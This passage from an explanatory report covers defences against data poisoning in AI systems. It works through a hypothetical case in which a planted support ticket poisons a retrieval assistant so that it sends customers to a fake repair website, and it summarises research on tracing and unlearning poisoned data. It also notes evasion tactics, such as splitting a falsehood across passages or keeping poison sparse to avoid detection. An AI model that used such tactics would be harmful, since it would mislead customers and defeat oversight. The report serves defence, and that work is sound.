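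A private test can still leak, because the headphone company sends its questions to the provider whenever it tests a model that the provider hosts. The contract should forbid the provider to train on the questions, and the reference answers should stay on the company's machines. The company can also replace a quarter of the questions every three months, so that none stays in use for more than a year. If it replaced them all at once, it couldn't tell whether a lower score came from a worse assistant or harder questions.

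Secrecy prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in an evaluation. OpenAI's reviewers found at least 200 broken tasks in the public set of SWE-Bench Pro. If those tasks had been private, the faults could have kept affecting comparisons between models without any competitor or customer being able to see why. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses the risks of relying on evaluators that hide part of their process. In Snowflake's test, the agent that solved the most tasks, 62 of 65, was Snowflake's own, in a mode that customers can't yet use. The result may well be accurate, but nobody outside the company can check it.

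An evaluator can let others check its test without publishing the live questions. It can publish a hash of the test before any model takes it and release the questions after retiring them, so that anyone can confirm it didn't change them to favour a particular model. It can also let an auditor read the live questions under a confidentiality agreement. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail showing known faults, requirements hidden in the tests, checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the questions.

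These measures matter most for public rankings, where thousands of companies rely on a test they can't repeat. The headphone company's test mainly affects its own decisions, so it can keep the questions secret from outsiders with little downside, provided more than one person inside the company can read them.

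## Defences that apply to all five kinds of data

A digital signature can protect a help page, a list of training examples or a file of test questions. Records of where data came from, limits on who may change it and saved earlier versions apply just as widely. None of these measures depends on how a particular attack works, so a company can set them up before it knows what an attacker will try.

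### What each measure proves

| Measure | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | Where the data came from, who changed it and where copies went | Whether the source was truthful |
| Hash | The data matches the version that someone hashed | Whether someone replaced both the data and the hash |
| Digital signature | The holder of a key signed exactly this version | Whether that version was harmless |
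| Write permissions | Only certain accounts could make the change | Whether their owners were honest and kept their passwords safe |
| Quarantine | New data waited before the system used it | Whether anyone examined it during the wait |
| Version history | What the data looked like on a given date | Which version was the last clean one |
| Rollback | The system is using an earlier version again | Whether that version already contained the poison |

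If the headphone company's software signs every ticket on arrival, the company can detect an edit an employee makes a month later, because the signature will no longer match. But if the customer lied in the ticket, the signature will still be valid.

An attacker who can edit the provenance record can hide a change to the data. ASD's ACSC and the agencies that wrote the May 2025 guidance with it therefore recommend a signed log that people can add to but not alter. A common way to build one is to include the previous entry's hash in each new hash:

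hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

H is the hash function. If someone changes entry 40, h₄₀ changes and so does every hash after it, so anyone who kept a copy of the latest hash can detect the edit. The company should give that copy to someone who can't edit the log. It should also record only the tickets' numbers and hashes in the log, not their text. Otherwise it couldn't delete Dana's ticket at her request without breaking the chain.

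Customers write the tickets, so write permissions can't stop them from adding text to the ticket archive. The permissions can still control where a ticket goes next. For example, the company could let support staff approve tickets for the search index but require a second person's approval for the fine-tuning set.

Quarantining new data gives those people time to inspect it. NIST describes three incidents in which attackers exploited systems that kept learning from new data. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations with Twitter users. Users corrupted it, and Microsoft took it down less than a day after its release. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted altered samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious files, which caused the service to misclassify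 that family. A delay would have given staff a chance to notice the attacks, but only if they were checking the data. Wikipedia's editors catch most vandalism within a day because many of them are watching, but holding a ticket in quarantine for a month doesn't make it safer if nobody reads it.

### Tracing one malicious ticket

In March, an outsider opens a ticket about a broken charging case and mentions that the company now sends all repairs to a website, which is fake. An employee closes the ticket without correcting the claim. In June, a customer complains that the assistant sent her to that site.

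If the company logs which passages the assistant retrieves for each answer, staff can find the ticket in minutes. If not, they can use RAGForensics, the tracing tool that Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, designed for this situation. It works from a reported question and its wrong answer:

1. The software retrieves the passages closest to the question, five in the main tests.
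2. A language model judges whether each passage pushes towards the reported answer.
3. The software sets aside the passages that do and searches again.
4. It stops when it has found five passages that don't.

The researchers tested the method on three public collections, with 50 wrong answers for each kind of attack. It classified 97.4% to 99.6% of passages correctly, missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the clean ones. When attackers who knew the method tried to mislead the judging model, it missed at most 4.7% of the poisoned passages.

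This method can't trace attacks meant to cause random errors, because they aim at no particular wrong answer that could be traced to a passage. Tests of InceptionRAG showed that falsehoods split across two passages also often survive it. The researchers instruct the judging model to ignore whether a passage is true, so it would flag an honest but outdated help page as readily as a planted ticket. A person should therefore read the flagged passages before deleting them. If the assistant still gives the wrong answer after they are deleted, the error probably comes from the model.

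After finding the passage, the company still has to find the other places where it has used the ticket since March. If each program that copied the ticket also copied its number, one search for that number finds most of the copies.

| Where the text went | How staff find it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval corpus | Passages with the ticket's number | Delete them and any saved answers based on them |
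| Vector index | Vectors linked to those passages | Delete them, including copies in backups |
| Fine-tuning set | The list of tickets used in the May training run | Remove the example, then test the model and decide whether to retrain |
| Test set | A reference answer that an employee copied from the ticket | Correct it from the signed policy and rerun the test |
| A help page or a saved note based on the ticket | A search for the fake website's address | Correct the page and delete the note |

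Copies in the last row may have no ticket number, because a person or the assistant rewrote the text. Searching for the exact address finds the copies that still contain it, but misses a page that says only that the company no longer does its own repairs.

Staff should first block the ticket in the archive, or the next indexing run will put the deleted passage back. They should correct the test before judging any other repair, because a test that lists the fake address as the correct answer would mark a repaired assistant as wrong. They should also keep a copy of the ticket where no program can index it, so they can use it to look for the attacker's other tickets.

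There may well be other manipulated tickets. *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, which studied image classifiers, found that when an attacker had manipulated 1% of the training data, removing 80% of the manipulated examples and retraining was not enough. In a set of 5,000 tickets, that would mean finding 40 of the 50 manipulated tickets and missing ten. The company should check tickets that come from the same account, have the same address, or make the same claim in different words.

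### The work of each repair

The times in the table are rough estimates for a company of this size.

| Repair | Work | Time | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a passage | Remove the text, its vector and saved answers | Minutes | Rewritten copies and effects on the model |
| Rebuild the index | Embed all approved text again and compare search results | Hours | Any false text that staff approved |
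| Retrain the fine-tuned model | Clean the examples, train from the original model and repeat all tests | Days | Poison that nobody found |
| Get a new model from the provider | Persuade the provider to investigate, or move to another model | Months, or never | Whatever is in the new model's training data |

Deleting the ticket's vectors is enough if the company knows which ones they are. It needs to rebuild the whole index if someone may have edited the vectors directly, or if it no longer trusts the encoder. Morris and colleagues paid $35 to embed about 350 million tokens in 2023. At that price, embedding an index of 2,000 passages with 300 tokens each, or 600,000 tokens in total, would cost about six cents. Most of the work is checking the text before the rebuild and the search results after it.

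The decision to retrain depends on whether the ticket affected the model. To test this, staff can switch off retrieval and ask the assistant about repairs. If it still gives the fake address, the model has learned it. This is unlikely with one ticket among 5,000, since fine-tuning attacks have usually needed dozens of examples. The test can miss a behaviour that needs a trigger, so if staff found 40 related tickets, they should retrain regardless of the result.

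Retraining has to start from the provider's original model, because further training of the poisoned one may leave the behaviour in place. In the meantime, the company can go back to an earlier fine-tuned model if it kept one from before March. That model's training data won't cover products released since then, but the help pages can supply those facts.

A provider can do little about a single ticket. If the outsider also posted the claim on the public forum, a crawler may have copied it into a pretraining corpus, but one page among trillions of tokens probably has no measurable effect. To undo a larger attack, the provider would have to retrain the model, which is very expensive, or try to make it unlearn the poisoned data.

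#### Why unlearning is not a substitute

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight methods of approximate unlearning on image classifiers and language models. They gave each method every poisoned example, more than a real victim would usually have. No method removed the effects of all the kinds of poisoning tested.

One of their tests works even if the poison doesn't visibly change the model's behaviour. The researchers add a small random pattern ξ to some training examples and keep a record of it. After unlearning, they compute g, which measures how the model's error on the original example changes when its input changes, and compare it with the pattern:

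I = (g · ξ) / (ε‖g‖)

Here ε is the size of the random pattern. If the altered examples no longer influence the model, g is unrelated to ξ and the values of I average about zero. A higher average means that some of their influence remains.

Pawelczyk and colleagues saw some promise in unlearning but concluded that it currently offers little benefit over retraining. *MUBox (2025)* found that unlearning results on image models varied with the method and the attack. One method stopped preserving the model's accuracy when the number of mislabelled pictures to forget rose from 2,500 to 5,000. *The Unseen Threat (2026)* reports that unlearned models can still differ detectably from retrained ones, even when all the training data was clean.

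Retraining still teaches the model any poison that nobody has found. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, a method called selective synaptic dampening removed one simple image backdoor when the researchers had identified only 10% of the manipulated data. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved on that method and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. So unlearning can sometimes beat retraining when most of the poison is still hidden. But this evidence comes from image models, and a company with 5,000 tickets can retrain so cheaply that it has little reason to risk unlearning.

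### Who is responsible for what

| Kind of data | The provider's part | The builder's part |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Choose and filter sources, keep records, test the model for backdoors | Ask for evidence, test the model, limit what it can do |
| Fine-tuning data | Protect uploaded files, screen them and test the result | Choose and record the examples, keep an earlier model |
| Retrieval corpus | Enforce permissions if it hosts the search | Decide who may write and approve documents |
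| Embeddings | Announce changes to the encoder | Protect the vectors and be able to rebuild them |
| Evaluation data | Publish test settings, don't train on customers' tests | Sign the test and control who can read it |

This division is based on what each party can do and what it knows. Only the provider can remove a page from the pretraining corpus, and only the headphone company knows that it does its own repairs.

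The joint guidance recommends that a builder who can't see the training data ask the provider for assurances and a formal certificate that its system is free from *known* compromised data. The word "known" makes the certificate much weaker, because a provider that never looked for poisoned data could sign it honestly. The guidance also suggests that providers describe their filtering and supply test results, which is more useful because a builder can at least judge whether the tests were serious.

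The headphone company should also ask for terms that help after an incident:

- a fixed model version, with notice before it changes
- prompt notice if the provider discovers poisoned training data
- the right to export its fine-tuning examples and test results
- a named contact who will investigate suspicious behaviour

A small company probably can't negotiate any of this with a large provider, but it can compare several providers' standard terms before choosing one. It can also follow NIST's advice to treat the model as an untrusted component and limit the harm its output can do, for instance through the cap on refunds.

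### What official bodies advise

The joint guidance comes from the US National Security Agency, the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is not binding. Its most practical recommendations are to sign the original data, have each person sign the changes they make, and verify the database's certificate before every training run. If the check fails, the organisation should stop the run and audit the whole database.

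One of the agencies' weaker suggestions is to add enough clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. Later experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that this helps mainly if the model trains on the clean data after the poisoned examples.

For web data, the agencies recommend relying on agreement between sources, such as accepting a picture and caption only if they appear together on many websites. This would stop an attacker who owns one lapsed domain, but it would do much less against the Pravda network, which has many sites.

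They also suggest that gradual changes in performance usually come from ordinary changes in the data, while abrupt ones point to an attack. The malicious repair ticket would fit neither pattern, since it changes the answer to one kind of question and barely affects the average score. A legitimate change to the returns policy could affect far more answers overnight.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy is also voluntary and mainly provides a common vocabulary for attacks and defences. In it, NIST recommends publishing hashes for downloaded datasets and using provenance information, but says that finding poison in a large corpus may be very difficult. Filters work better when the attacker controls a large share of the data, so a careful attacker can accept a weaker attack to lower the chance of detection. NIST therefore lists "poison forensics", tracing an attack back to the training examples behind it, as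 a further defence for when filters fail.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has binding rules on data, but the main ones for builders cover only systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for uses such as hiring, as well as certain safety components of products. An assistant that answers questions about headphones would not normally count as high-risk, but an AI system that the headphone company used to rank job applicants probably would.

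The amended text of the EU AI Act in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers of high-risk systems to manage their training, validation and testing data. They must consider where the data came from and how they collected, labelled and cleaned it. The data must be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible. These duties may fall on a company that builds a high-risk product on someone else's model, because the Act can count that company as the provider. The article has no specific rule for documents that a system retrieves or for their embeddings.

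The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve data poisoning, model poisoning and attacks on confidentiality. It doesn't mention retrieval corpora, but they probably come under its general requirement that systems resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their output by exploiting vulnerabilities. Lawyers could still argue over whether a customer counts as unauthorised if they only filled in a ticket form, as the company had invited them to do.

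Neither article applies yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Rule or guidance | Status | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's taxonomy | Advice | Published March 2025 |
| Joint guidance on AI data security | Advice | Published May 2025 |
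| Articles 10 and 15, for listed uses such as hiring | Binding | December 2, 2027 |
| Articles 10 and 15, for AI in regulated products | Binding | August 2, 2028 |

Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A high-risk system that meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, will count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

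The amendment also helps builders get what they need from model suppliers. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the builder the information and technical access needed to comply, and can now be fined if it doesn't. The exemption for free, open-source components doesn't cover general-purpose models. These duties start on the same dates as Articles 10 and 15. A builder whose product isn't high-risk has no right to this information or access under these rules.

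The delay mostly didn't affect the rules for providers of general-purpose models. HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking* reports that from August 2, 2026 the EU's AI Office can demand information, order changes and impose fines. The headphone company can't use those powers, but it may benefit from what the AI Office makes providers disclose.

### Signs of adoption

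No public statistics seem to exist on how many companies keep signed provenance records, rehearse a rollback or ask providers for certificates. The available evidence is indirect. Some maintainers of image datasets added hashes after researchers warned them, but others later released datasets without any. Kiribuchi and colleagues matched their list of eleven attacks to NIST's numbering, so at least one other government body uses NIST's taxonomy as a reference, but this does not show whether companies use the defences in it.

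The European Union said it postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare. Companies that wanted to prepare early for Article 15 therefore had no finished standard to follow when the amendment passed in July 2026.
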